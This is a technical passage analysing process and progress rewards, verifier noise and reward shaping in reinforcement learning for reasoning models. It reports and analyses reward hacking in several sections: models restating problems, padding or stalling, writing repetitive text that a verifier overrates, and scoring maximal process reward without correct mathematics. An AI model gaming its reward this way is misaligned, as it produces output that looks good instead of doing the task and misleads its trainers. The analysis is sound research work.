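If the final score comes from the verifier instead of the checker, a solution's total depends on how convincing the finished text looks. Suppose the verifier gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a correct one 0.5. With α = 5, the wrong solution earns 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and the correct one earns 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, before the subtraction common to both.

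### Why Q-values don't cancel

Rewarding the prover's Q-values instead can change which policy is optimal. Jia and colleagues prove this in Theorem 7 with an example where the policy that maximizes summed Q-values loses 1/3 of the achievable reward. In the example, a solution has two steps, an opening and a finish, and the final reward can be a fraction. The prover always chooses the first opening and, after either opening, the worse of two finishes.

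| Opening | Reward for the best finish | Reward for the prover's finish | Q-values, opening + best finish | Progress, opening + best finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Second | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Summed Q-values are higher for the second opening because they count part of its reward twice. The policy receives 1/2 for reaching a prefix from which the prover would get 1/2, and then the full 2/3 for finishing. Progress rewards subtract the 1/2 that the policy has already received. The totals in the last column match the real rewards because the prover's expected reward in this example is zero.

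The theorem assumes that Q-values are the only reward. If the outcome reward is added and the Q-values are given weight α, the first opening earns 1 + α and the second earns 2/3 + 7α/6. The policy then prefers the first opening, which has the higher outcome reward, only when α is below 2.

An experiment with images shows a similar problem in practice. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that can write code to crop or enlarge an image before it answers a question. The model must answer just before it uses this tool and again afterwards. A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −1, and failing to give a valid answer scores 0. The process reward is the second score minus the first.

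With this reward, the model averaged 72.0% over five benchmarks. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead, it averaged 67.5%. Under the sum, its training accuracy rose fastest at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO. The model could raise the sum by writing an answer early in its reasoning, but this doesn't raise the difference because it adds the same amount to both scores.

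### What the guarantee costs

Under summed credit, the credit for step h consists of the final outcome and the progress from that step onwards:

$$c_h = R + \alpha\left[R - V^{\mu}(s_h)\right] = (1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^{\mu}(s_h)$$

Subtracting the prover's value at $s_h$, like subtracting any potential, leaves the average update unchanged. The remaining update is the outcome update multiplied by 1 + α, so the prover doesn't change its direction.

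The subtracted value can affect noise, for better or worse. If training also subtracts its own accurate estimate of the average credit at each prefix, as many policy gradient methods do, the prover disappears completely and the credit becomes

$$(1+\alpha)\left[R - V^{\pi}(s_h)\right]$$

The multiplier can still matter when training includes a penalty for straying from the original model. The penalty doesn't grow with the reward, so setting α = 5 has the same effect as keeping the outcome reward unchanged and cutting the penalty to a sixth. This may change the compromise between accuracy and staying close to the original model, but the change doesn't depend on the prover's judgements.

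### Crediting each step on its own

Jia and colleagues present Theorem 6 as a guarantee for Setlur and colleagues' approach, which they describe as running a policy gradient algorithm with learned progress as the reward. Such an algorithm would normally sum the progress of later steps, but the effective reward in Setlur and colleagues' training rule, $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, includes no later progress. The implementation they describe is consistent with this formula, because the baseline they subtract predicts the average effective reward at each prefix.

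The two readings are easy to confuse because, at the current policy, the progress term in Setlur and colleagues' objective has the same value as summed progress, J(π) − J(μ). But its gradient is different because it ignores how changing the opening affects which prefixes the policy reaches later. This omission has no effect when the policy is its own prover, since its average progress at every later prefix is zero. With a different prover, the later averages reflect how much better or worse the policy does than the prover from that point on, and single-step credit leaves them out.

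The analysis of single-step credit below is a direct calculation from Setlur and colleagues' formula, not a published result, and the numbers in the example are invented.

Suppose the policy can open a solution with a safe step or a bold one. The prover's chance of success is 30% before either step, 50% after the safe step and 10% after the bold one. But the base policy succeeds 70% of the time after the safe step and 90% after the bold one, so an outcome-optimal policy takes the bold step.

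| | Safe step | Bold step |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy's chance of success afterwards | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Prover's chance of success afterwards | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Progress of the step itself | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Average progress of all later steps | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Single-step credit, α = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Single-step credit, α = 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Single-step credit, α = 5 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Summed credit, α = 3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
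| Summed credit, α = 5 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

With single-step credit, the safe step gets 0.7 + 0.2α and the bold step gets 0.9 − 0.2α, so the safe step gets more whenever α is above 0.5. A policy that starts out choosing each step half the time solves 80% of such problems. Training it with α above 0.5 makes it choose the safe step more often, and its success rate falls towards 70%. Training on outcome reward alone would raise the success rate towards 90%.

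Summed credit avoids this mistake. The bold step lowers the prover's chance of success to 0.1, but the policy then finishes correctly 90% of the time, so the later steps earn 0.8 on average, compared with only 0.2 after the safe step. With the outcome reward included, the bold step's total is higher by 0.2 × (1 + α), so it stays ahead whatever the value of α.

The weights of 5 and 3 that Setlur and colleagues used in training are well above the threshold in this example.

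Single-step credit also favors the wrong opening in Jia and colleagues' example. Assume the policy has learned the best finish after each opening. The first opening then gets a credit of 1 + 0 and the second gets 2/3 + α/2, so the second gets more credit when α is above 2/3, and the policy loses the same 1/3 as with summed Q-values. Their result that any policy's advantage can serve as the reward holds only if training adds up the advantages over the rest of the solution.

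### When the prover overrules the policy

The same comparison works at any prefix. Let $a^*$ be the step with the higher chance of success under the base policy, and let b be another step. Single-step credit favours b if

$$\alpha\left[Q^{\mu}(s,b) - Q^{\mu}(s,a^*)\right] > Q^{\pi}(s,a^*) - Q^{\pi}(s,b)$$

A reversal therefore requires the prover's Q-value to be higher for the worse step, and that gap, multiplied by α, must exceed the base policy's gap in favour of the better step. If the prover's gap is 10 percentage points, the ranking reverses when the base policy's gap is less than 50 points at α = 5, or less than 30 points at α = 3. The prover can't cause a reversal at the final step, where both Q-values equal the outcome.

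Single-step progress doesn't correspond to a shaped reward with its own optimum, because the average update is not the gradient of any function. Changing the policy at the opening changes how often it reaches a later prefix, and so changes the process part of the update there. Changing the policy at the later prefix has no effect on the process part of the update at the opening. If the update were a gradient, these two effects would be equal. It is therefore more useful to ask where training settles and how much worse than the best policy the result can be.

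Suppose training settles on a policy $\hat\pi$ that always takes the step with the highest effective reward at every prefix. Combining this condition with the performance difference lemma gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(Q^{\mu}(s_h,\hat a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\right)\right]$$

The sum is taken along solutions generated by an outcome-optimal policy $\pi^*$. At each prefix, $a_h$ is the step this policy takes and $\hat a_h$ is the step the trained policy would take. The loss can't exceed α times the total amount by which the trained policy's steps score higher than those of $\pi^*$ under the prover. In the example with the safe step, this limit is 0.4α. It equals the actual loss of 0.2 at α = 0.5, where the preferred step changes, and becomes looser as α grows.

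Setlur and colleagues' theory requires a prover that isn't too misaligned with the base policy. But if the prover stays fixed while the policy improves, as theirs did, the two can become misaligned even if they started out aligned.

Suppose the prover in the example is a frozen copy of the starting policy. At first, both succeed 50% of the time after the safe step and 10% of the time after the bold one, so the safe step is better. If the policy then learns to finish from the bold step, the prover's success rates don't change, and progress rewards still treat the bold step as a mistake. Progress rewards also make the policy less likely to learn to do so. At the start, a weight of α = 5 makes the push towards the safe step six times as strong as under outcome reward, so the policy soon has few chances to practise what follows the bold step.

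The training results suggest that such reversals did not dominate. Setlur and colleagues report that most values of α between 0.5 and 6 did at least somewhat better than outcome reward alone. Their runs lasted 10,000 iterations for the smaller model and 5,000 for the larger one, so the results show that the rewards helped over that period, but not where longer training would settle. Continuing a finished run with α set to zero could help answer this. If accuracy rose faster than before the change, the prover had probably been limiting the policy's improvement.

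### Keeping the best policy on top

The simplest fix is to make α smaller. The bound above shrinks in proportion to α, and because only finitely many solutions are possible below a given length, some positive α is small enough to leave the best policy unchanged. That value may be tiny, because two steps can differ very little in their chance of success. Lowering α to zero during training, as Behboudian and colleagues do with advice, avoids guessing that value, provided the policy can by then learn from outcomes alone.

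Another option is a prover that always agrees with the current policy about which step is best. The effective reward then favours that step for every α, so training can converge only to a policy that takes the step with the best outcome at every prefix. By the performance difference lemma, no policy can do better.

A Best-of-K version of the current policy meets this condition because it ranks steps in the same order as the policy itself. In the example, a Best-of-4 prover would succeed 99.2% of the time after the safe step and 99.99% of the time after the bold one. At α = 5, this difference adds 0.04 to the bold step's lead of 0.2. But the guarantee depends on keeping the prover up to date, which requires fresh rollouts or repeated retraining of the verifier. A Best-of-K version of an earlier policy can rank steps differently from the current policy, as any other frozen prover can.

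A perfect prover would also be safe. It never ranks a worse step above a better one, so the right-hand side of the bound is at most zero. However, it would provide almost no guidance, because it would succeed from every unfinished prefix and show no progress until the final answer.

A quality score can also multiply the outcome reward instead of being added to it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, do this with a model that scores the whole line of reasoning for organisation and efficiency. With $r_v$ = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a quality score q between 0 and 1, and a weight w, the reward is

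$$r = r_v\,(1 - w + w\,q)$$

A wrong answer earns nothing however good the reasoning looks, so safe-looking text can't earn more than a correct solution. Zhang and colleagues state that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because a policy that always gives correct answers with untidy reasoning is optimal for outcomes but not for this reward. The reward can also favor a less accurate method when the policy can't succeed every time. With w set to 0.2, as in their work, a method that succeeds 60% of the time with a quality of 0.3 earns 0.52 on average, while one that succeeds 55% of the time with a quality of 0.95 earns 0.54.

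The multiplier never falls below 0.8, so preferring the tidier method can lose at most a fifth of the best success rate. Adding single-step progress to the reward has no such limit at the weights that Setlur and colleagues used. However, multiplying gives every failed attempt a score of zero, even one that got most of the way, so the score doesn't help on problems that the model never solves.

### Discounting, normalisation and truncation

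Even summed progress keeps its guarantee only if the training code preserves the cancellation. A discount factor γ below 1 breaks it when the code computes progress as a plain difference and then discounts later rewards. The discounted progress of a solution adds up to

$$\gamma^{H-1}R - V^{\mu}(s_1) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=2}^{H}\gamma^{h-2}\,V^{\mu}(s_h)$$

The last term rewards the policy for spending time at prefixes with high value under the prover, which adds a small amount of the Q-value reward that fails in Theorem 7. The discount factor γ controls how much credit a step gets for later progress, from all of it at γ = 1 to none at γ = 0, where the step gets credit only for its own progress.

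A discount factor close to 1 can still have a large effect over many tokens. In the example of the safe and bold steps, if the prover's chance of success doesn't change again until the answer appears n tokens later, the bold step is certain to stay ahead at every α only if $\gamma^n$ is at least 2/3. With γ = 0.99, this allows about 40 tokens, less than a short paragraph. The shaping form $\gamma V^{\mu}(s') - V^{\mu}(s)$ solves the problem if γ matches the one used in training and the final value is handled correctly.

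Group normalisation in GRPO can either cancel the prover's contribution to the reward or distort it. If every token receives the total reward of its attempt, the contribution cancels, as the PRM's does under GRM. Subtracting the group's average removes the prover's starting value, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + α.

The result changes if the code normalises the rewards of individual steps before adding them up. Suppose eight attempts of ten steps each all fail, and the prover's chance of success at the start was 0.4. The average progress per step is −0.04. Normalising subtracts this average, so a step that makes no progress earns +0.04 divided by the standard deviation. The total now depends on the number of steps, and in a group of failed attempts, longer ones earn more.

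Feng and colleagues point out that the difference between their model's answers before and after using the tool has the form of a shaping reward, and they give the standard invariance proof for such rewards. But they call this "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee" for their method, because they apply the reward to whole attempts after GRPO normalisation, and because a single forced answer only approximates the value of a prefix. They do not claim that taking differences reduces noise, and note that it may increase it.

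Their reward departs from shaping in two further ways. First, they switch it off when using the tool turns a right answer into a wrong one, so gains and losses no longer cancel, although a separate outcome reward still penalises the wrong answer. Second, they reward only the change from the first forced answer to the second, whereas full shaping would also include the change over the reasoning before the tool call. Without that earlier change, the model can get more reward by not settling on an answer until it has used the tool.

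For example, suppose that a right answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −1, and answering directly is right 95% of the time. The average reward is then 0.90. Leaving the question open and then using the tool is right 90% of the time, which gives an average of 0.80. But each success also changes the answer's score from −1 to +1. At the process weight of 0.15 that Feng and colleagues used, this adds an average of 0.9 × 2 × 0.15 = 0.27. The less accurate method therefore receives 1.07 and the more accurate one 0.90, before normalisation and their rules for distributing credit among tokens. There is no sign that their model exploited this. Its responses became shorter during training, which they attribute to more selective tool use.

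If a response reaches the length limit without an answer, its outcome reward is 0, and the last progress reward must count the prover's chance of success as falling to 0. Suppose that chance rises from 0.3 to 0.9 before the response is cut off. If the code leaves out the final drop, the attempt earns 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 at α = 5, while committing to an answer that is right half the time would earn only 0.5 + 5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 1.5 on average. With the drop included, the unfinished attempt earns −1.5, the same as any other failure.

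## Whether progress rewards remove the incentive to stop at safe partial work

A policy that has made some progress can stop there, pad its solution, or risk a difficult step. Progress rewards discourage stopping only if the last step is penalized for any progress that didn't lead to a correct answer, and that penalty also counts against the earlier steps. Setlur and colleagues' single-step credit doesn't count the penalty against earlier steps. Some newer methods deliberately omit the penalty, because partial progress helps distinguish one failed attempt from another.

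### The model that restated every problem

The clearest case of safe partial work is the "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" behavior that appeared in several runs when Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's Q-values instead of its progress. The model never recovered, even though solving the problem would have earned more under the same reward.

The paper's main text describes these models as only producing restatements and solving nothing. The samples in its appendix are less extreme, because the model goes on to calculate after the opening line. It correctly gives 5n + 10 as the sum of five consecutive integers starting at n, but it evaluates x² + y² − z² + 2xy at x = −3, y = 5 and z = −4 as −2, when the answer is −12.

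Setlur and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, which could make the habit persist. Suppose the prover solves a problem 98% of the time, and restating the problem leaves that unchanged. With α = 3, the restatement gets a reward of 2.94 under $Q^{\mu}$ and 0 under $A^{\mu}$. A useful opening that raises the prover's chance to 99% gets 2.97 and 0.03. Under $Q^{\mu}$, sampling either opening makes it much more likely, so an early run of restatements can reinforce itself. If the model comes to restate the problem 99% of the time, about 72% of batches of 32, the size Setlur and colleagues used, contain no other opening, so training usually has nothing better to reinforce.

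This explanation is incomplete because the training code also subtracts a learned estimate of the average credit at each prefix, which should remove nearly all of the 2.94 once the estimate is accurate. The estimate starts from a copy of the base policy, so the habit may have formed before the estimate became accurate.

Rewarding progress removes the incentive to take empty steps, but it may not be enough to make the policy attempt a hard step, because such a step can have negative progress.

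### Stopping after two good steps

Suppose the prover's chance of success starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.4 and then 0.6 as the policy writes two useful steps. The policy then stops without a correct answer. The last step takes the chance from 0.6 to 0, so the solution's total progress is

$$0.2 + 0.2 - 0.6 = -0.2$$

A policy that fails immediately also gets −0.2, while one that solves the problem gets 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = +0.8. Partial work therefore doesn't increase the total reward unless it leads to a correct answer.

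Now suppose the training code leaves the last step unscored, perhaps because the verifier only scores unfinished prefixes. Stopping then keeps the 0.4 earned so far. The only way to continue is a step that lowers the prover's chance of success to 0.3, after which the policy finishes correctly 20% of the time. At α = 1, continuing earns 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 in progress and an average of 0.2 in outcome reward, for a total of 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 for stopping.

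| α | Stop, last step unscored | Continue, last step unscored | Stop, last step scored | Continue, last step scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.70 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

With the last step unscored, stopping earns more whenever α is above 2/3. With the last step scored, continuing earns more at every α.

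Because the differences cancel, one step worth 0.2 and four steps worth 0.05 each have the same total. Splitting a step therefore does not increase the total reward, whereas it does in the method of Liu and colleagues.

### The same choice under correctness scores

Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to each useful step and also to any correct remark that makes no progress. A risky attempt, which we count as one step, scores 0.9 if it works and −0.9 if it fails. A correct final answer adds an outcome reward of 1.

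| What the policy does after two useful steps | Sum of scores | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Adds one idle remark and stops | 2.70 | 0.90 |
| Makes the bold attempt (average, with outcome reward) | 1.46 | −0.34 |

Both rules favour avoiding the attempt. The minimum removes the reward for padding but still penalises the risk of a wrong step, so the attempt is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than 7.2. Under the sum, a correct answer worth 7.2 is enough to make the attempt better than one idle remark, but it would have to be worth about 48 to make the attempt better than ten. In this example, a large enough outcome reward can therefore make the attempt worthwhile under the minimum, but under the sum, enough padding can outweigh any outcome reward.

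Studies cited in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describe some models trained on math that add many correct but unnecessary steps and others that write extremely few. Accuracy did not improve in either case. The one-step and empty answers that Cheng and colleagues observed are examples of the second pattern.

### Stalling under single-step credit

In Setlur and colleagues' effective reward, $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, the progress term covers only the current step. At the prefix where the prover's chance of success is 0.6, this term is zero for an idle remark, $-0.3\alpha$ for the bold step, and $-0.6\alpha$ for ending without a correct answer. The last penalty applies only to the final step, so it doesn't discourage the idle remarks before it. If the response reaches its length limit, the penalty applies to whatever the model was writing at the time.

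The outcome term doesn't correct this. If the policy would keep stalling until the end, an idle remark gets 0 credit and the bold step gets 0.2 − 0.3α, so stalling gets more credit when α is above 2/3. The threshold is the same when the last step is unscored, because both comparisons omit the final loss of 0.6.

Progress rewards favor delaying the bold step, even for a policy that would eventually take it. If the policy would take the step right after an idle remark, the remark's credit is 0.2, which is higher than the bold step's credit of 0.2 − 0.3α for every positive α. The same comparison applies after each further remark.

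Scoring the last step at least ends the delay. At the last prefix that leaves enough room to finish, the bold step has a credit of 0.2 − 0.3α and giving up has −0.6α, so the bold step is always better. A policy that maximised this credit perfectly would pad its solution until that prefix and then take the bold step. It would do so without losing accuracy, provided it could recognise that prefix. If the last step is unscored, giving up has a credit of 0, and for α above 2/3 the policy never takes the bold step.

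Summed credit carries the final loss back to every earlier step. Stalling until the end then has a credit of −0.6α, while the bold step has a credit of 0.2 − 0.4α, which is higher by 0.2 × (1 + α). Stalling first and trying later has the same credit as trying at once, so the policy has no incentive to pad or to avoid padding.

These calculations apply the formula to invented numbers. In practice, Setlur and colleagues' models became more accurate, which makes widespread stalling unlikely. The researchers capped responses at 512 tokens, so a more direct test for stalling would be to measure the share of responses that reach the cap without an answer.

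The closest experiment is in *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to carry out long tasks on a command line. After every turn, the environment scores the agent's files against a hidden answer key, from 0 for untouched files to 1 for a complete solution. The main method rewards the change in this score and uses summed credit. A comparison run instead credited each turn with the score itself and nothing from later turns. Agents in that run took longer and more often ran out of context, the amount of text they can process, before submitting anything.

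The run changed both the reward and the way credit was assigned, so the longer attempts, which look like stalling, may not come from the reward change alone. Before normalisation, the score and the change in the score would push the agent in the same direction on average if both were single-step rewards, just as $Q^{\mu}$ and $A^{\mu}$ do. The longer attempts must then come from extra noise, the missing credit for later turns or the normalisation. The effect on results is also unclear, since in five attempts per task the main method solved two of 18 test tasks at least once and the comparison run solved one.

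### Bonuses for milestones

A designer can also reward particular achievements, such as finding a key, instead of estimating the chance of success. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had language models write such rewards for agents in small grid worlds. In one world, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

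With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, an endless run of forward steps, each rewarded with 0.02, has a total discounted reward of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. Even if a third of the moves are turns that receive no reward, the total is about 1.3. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the agent gets more by walking in circles.

Giving each bonus only once removes this loop. But Wang and colleagues point out that one-time bonuses can still change which attempts earn more. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, and each of two milestones earns a bonus of 0.2. A safe route passes both milestones but never reaches the goal, so it earns 0.4. A shortcut that skips them and succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.3 on average. With potential-based shaping, the agent would lose the 0.4 at the end, leaving 0 for the safe route and 0.3 for the shortcut.

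Without discounting, a one-time bonus of 0.2 for each milestone equals the change in a potential, defined as 0.2 times the number of milestones passed. Like summed PRM scores, these bonuses differ from potential-based shaping only in that the potential does not return to zero at the end of the episode.

Wang and colleagues draw this contrast from theory. Their results don't test it, because none of their main training conditions required potential-based rewards. The results do show that bonuses can help or hurt. Human-written rewards raised success on a larger DoorKey grid from 2.3% to 100%. In FourRooms, a navigation task with no intermediate goals, success was 17.7% with them and 27.2% without.

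### Keeping credit for unfinished work

Hu and colleagues deliberately leave out the final return to zero. An attempt's total reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{passes}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where the first term is 1 if the submitted work passes and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi(s_T)$ is the progress score at the end.

Keeping the final progress score in the reward lets a model learn from groups of attempts that all fail. In one group of eight attempts at repairing a data warehouse, two agents submitted incomplete work, five ran out of context, and one completed the warehouse but never submitted it. A pass-or-fail reward gives all eight zero. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero also gives them a total of zero, because every attempt starts from a score of 0. Keeping the final score ranks the attempts by how far they got, but it also rewards unfinished work.

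Under this rule, any attempt that passes earns 1.25, and no failed attempt can earn more than 0.25. But an agent has to choose a plan before it knows the outcome, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for passing can reverse when success is uncertain. A plan that reliably stops at 90% progress earns 0.225. A riskier plan that passes with probability p, and otherwise earns nothing, earns 1.25p on average. Stopping therefore earns more if p is below 0.18.

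Fu and colleagues give unfinished work much more weight. Their reward counts how many of a solution's intermediate results an attempt reaches, and an attempt that reaches the final answer gets credit for all of them. An attempt that reaches nine of ten results but not the final answer therefore earns 90% as much as a correct solution. They point out that failed attempts would not keep this credit under potential-based shaping.

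| Reward | Stops with 90% done | Solves the task | Stopping earns more if the risky plan succeeds less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0 | 1 | Never |
| Pass or fail, plus shaping with a final potential of zero | 0 | 1 | Never |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.225 | 1.25 | 18% of the time |
| Fu and colleagues, scaled to a maximum of 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 90% of the time |

The comparison assumes that progress starts at zero and that the risky plan leaves nothing of value when it fails. Fu and colleagues' measure partly avoids the problem, because a later mistake can't take away a result the model has already reached. After nine results, attempting the tenth doesn't reduce measured progress. The conflict arises earlier, when the model chooses between an approach that reliably produces intermediate results and one that may lead directly to the answer.

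Fu and colleagues prove that their reward has the same optimal policies as outcome reward, provided some policy reaches the goal almost surely. Such a policy exists in principle for a problem with a known answer, because it could write a correct solution every time. But the model in training may be unable to learn that policy, and the proof doesn't cover the choice among the imperfect policies it can learn.

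The weight on progress limits how much this can lower the success rate. Because every success counts as full progress, a policy's average final progress is between its success rate and 1. So if final progress keeps a weight of α, choosing the policy with the higher total reward can lower the success rate by at most α/(1 + α). This is 20 percentage points at Hu and colleagues' weight of 0.25, and 83 points at the weight of 5 that Setlur and colleagues used for their smaller model.

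### A better policy that training doesn't reach

Removing the incentive to stop early does not guarantee that training will find a policy that continues. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to divide a task into subtasks and write a progress function for each, then rewards the agent with the change in overall progress. The paper says that its theorem rules out "deceptive" or "short-sighted" behaviour, and that shaping will not affect the convergence of learning algorithms. The theorem supports neither claim, because it is a guarantee about the optimal policy and not about the learning process or the policy it produces.

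Take the example of the bold step again, with summed credit and the last step scored. If the policy attempts the step with probability p, the average push towards attempting it is proportional to

$$p(1-p) \times 0.2\,(1+\alpha)$$

The push toward trying is always positive, but it is 25 times weaker at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, only one response in 500 succeeds, and about 98% of groups of eight contain no success. A policy that has almost stopped trying will therefore be slow to start again, even though trying is better, so progress rewards need to work before stopping early becomes a habit.

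An agent that earns high reward but rarely succeeds isn't necessarily stuck. Wang and colleagues' system flagged a reward function if the average reward in a short trial was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, and a language model then revised it. In a rerun on KeyCorridor, another task with a key and a door, the success rate was 71% with this check and 100% without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms led the language model to spoil useful rewards. But each figure comes from only three runs, and the standard version of their method scored from 35% to 87% on this task in different experiments.

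### When the outcome reward itself pays for partial work

So far, only correct solutions have earned an outcome reward. Programming tasks often allow partial credit. Hu and colleagues compare six earlier collections of training tasks for agents. Five use a pass-or-fail grade, and the sixth, SETA, uses the fraction of tests passed.

Suppose an agent has written a program that passes nine of ten tests. A redesign has a 50% chance of passing all ten and a 50% chance of passing only two. If the outcome reward is the fraction of tests passed, keeping the current program earns 0.9, while the redesign earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The agent therefore does better by stopping, even though only the redesign could pass all ten tests.

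Adding summed progress rewards doesn't remove the incentive to stop at safe partial work, because they preserve the ranking given by the outcome reward. At α = 5, they widen the gap between stopping there and trying for a complete solution from 0.3 to 1.8. The prover's value also becomes the expected fraction of tests passed, so passing an easy test counts as progress even if it doesn't bring a complete solution closer.

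Whether this is a flaw depends on the task. If the tests check ten independent features, a program with nine of them may be worth nine-tenths as much, and stopping there is sensible. If the program is useless until every test passes, the outcome reward should be pass or fail. The fraction of tests passed can then serve as a potential that returns to zero at the end, which removes the reward for stopping at nine. But when every attempt fails, the average update is again zero, so developers who need the model to learn from failed attempts may want to keep some partial credit at a low weight, as Hu and colleagues do.

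## Whether progress can be measured well enough to reward

Researchers can measure progress with little enough compute to train on it, but these low-compute measurements are either noisy or capture something narrower than the chance of success. A single step often changes that chance by less than the sampling error of a typical estimate. A learned verifier smooths out the sampling error but introduces errors of its own, which a policy can learn to exploit. Several methods from 2026 avoid a separate verifier by making the model answer partway through a solution and checking that answer against the known one.

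### The error in a difference

If N rollouts from a prefix succeed with probability p, the estimated success rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Progress subtracts one such estimate from another. When the two sets of rollouts are independent, their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{Q(1-Q)}{N} + \frac{V(1-V)}{N}}$$

Setlur and colleagues used 20 rollouts per prefix. At a success rate of 0.5, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.16. The last column below gives the chance that a step appears to make no progress or do harm when it actually raises the success rate from 0.45 to 0.55.

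| Rollouts per prefix | Error of one estimate | Error of progress | Chance that a +0.10 step measures as zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 9% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.035 | Under 1% |

The absolute error is smaller on hard problems, but so is the progress. If a step doubles the chance of success from 0.02 to 0.04, and we run 20 rollouts from the prefix before the step and 20 from the prefix after it, all 40 fail about 30% of the time, and the measured progress is zero.

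The weight on the process reward, α, also multiplies the error in measured progress. At α = 5, an error of 0.16 becomes 0.79, while the outcome of a single attempt has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Progress estimated directly from 20 rollouts would therefore add more noise than the outcome reward has.

A trained verifier does better than this because it learns from many prefixes at once, which averages out much of the noise in individual labels. Its errors on neighbouring prefixes also tend to be similar, since the two texts differ by one line. If each prediction has a typical error of σ, and the errors on neighbouring prefixes have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in progress is

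$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

When the errors in two value estimates are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), as for separate rollouts, subtracting one estimate from the other makes the error 1.41 times as large as that of a single estimate. With ρ = 0.5 the error is unchanged, and with ρ = 0.9 it falls by more than half. A verifier that overrates every prefix of a problem by 0.2 still measures progress on that problem correctly.

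Sampling noise varies each time, so it slows training without pushing the policy in any particular direction. But a verifier makes the same mistake whenever it scores the same text, so the policy can learn to write text that the verifier overrates.

### More prefixes or more rollouts

Setlur and colleagues used 6 million rollouts for each base policy. With that many, they could have labelled 6 million prefixes with one rollout each, or 60,000 prefixes with 100 rollouts each. A label from a single rollout is always 0 or 1, with a standard error of 0.5 when the chance of success is 50%. Averaging 100 rollouts would reduce that error to 0.05, but the labels would cover far fewer prefixes.

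Simple regression theory favours more prefixes. When a model with d adjustable quantities learns from M prefixes with n rollouts each, label noise adds roughly this much variance to its predictions:

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d}{M\,n}$$

The noise here depends only on the total number of rollouts, Mn. Spreading the same total over more prefixes adds no noise and gives broader coverage, so one rollout per prefix should always be best.

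Setlur and colleagues found this only for small budgets. With large budgets, the verifier improved more from extra rollouts per prefix. They don't test why, but two departures from the simple theory could explain it: a 9-billion-parameter verifier can memorise individual labels, including their noise, and new seed solutions to the same problems increasingly resemble the old ones.

The comparison measured beam search with a fixed 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. In reinforcement learning the policy changes, so the verifier has to score prefixes that its seed solutions may not cover. Covering a wide range of prefixes therefore probably helps more in reinforcement learning than the search results suggest.

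### When the policy moves away from the verifier

A fixed verifier can go wrong in two ways as the policy improves. First, the prover's chance of success may no longer be a suitable way to judge the policy's steps, even if the verifier still predicts it accurately. Second, the verifier's predictions may become inaccurate because the policy now writes text unlike the verifier's training data.

Training makes the second problem worse by favouring whatever scores highest. Suppose several steps make equal progress and the verifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, it overrates the highest-scoring of eight steps by 0.14 and the highest-scoring of a thousand by 0.32. As a policy tries more variations, it becomes more likely to find the ones that the verifier overrates most. One of Cheng and colleagues' runs ended when the policy found long, repetitive solutions that the verifier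 overrated.

In the extreme case, a model learns to write responses that score well whether or not the mathematics is correct. This happened in *PAPO* (2026), a paper on combining process and outcome rewards, when a model was trained on process scores alone. Its training reward reached the maximum of 1.0 by step 1,000. With outcome rewards, or with the paper's combination of process and outcome rewards, the training reward levelled off between about 55% and 62%.

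Setlur and colleagues saw no such collapse. Rewards from the fixed verifier kept helping even after their policies had surpassed both provers. The outcome reward in their training probably limited the damage. They expect updating the prover during training to help further, but they could not try it.

Retraining the verifier as the policy changes could keep its scores accurate. *Length Value Model* (2026), which models response length token by token, warns that the standard guarantee of potential-based shaping no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. Müller and Kudenko retrain their potential throughout training, relying on Devlin and Kudenko's proof that the guarantee still holds as long as the scores within one solution cancel.

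The remaining obstacle is the amount of compute that fresh rollouts require. Stopping the model midway and making it answer takes much less compute, and the measurement always comes from the current policy.

### Asking for an answer midway

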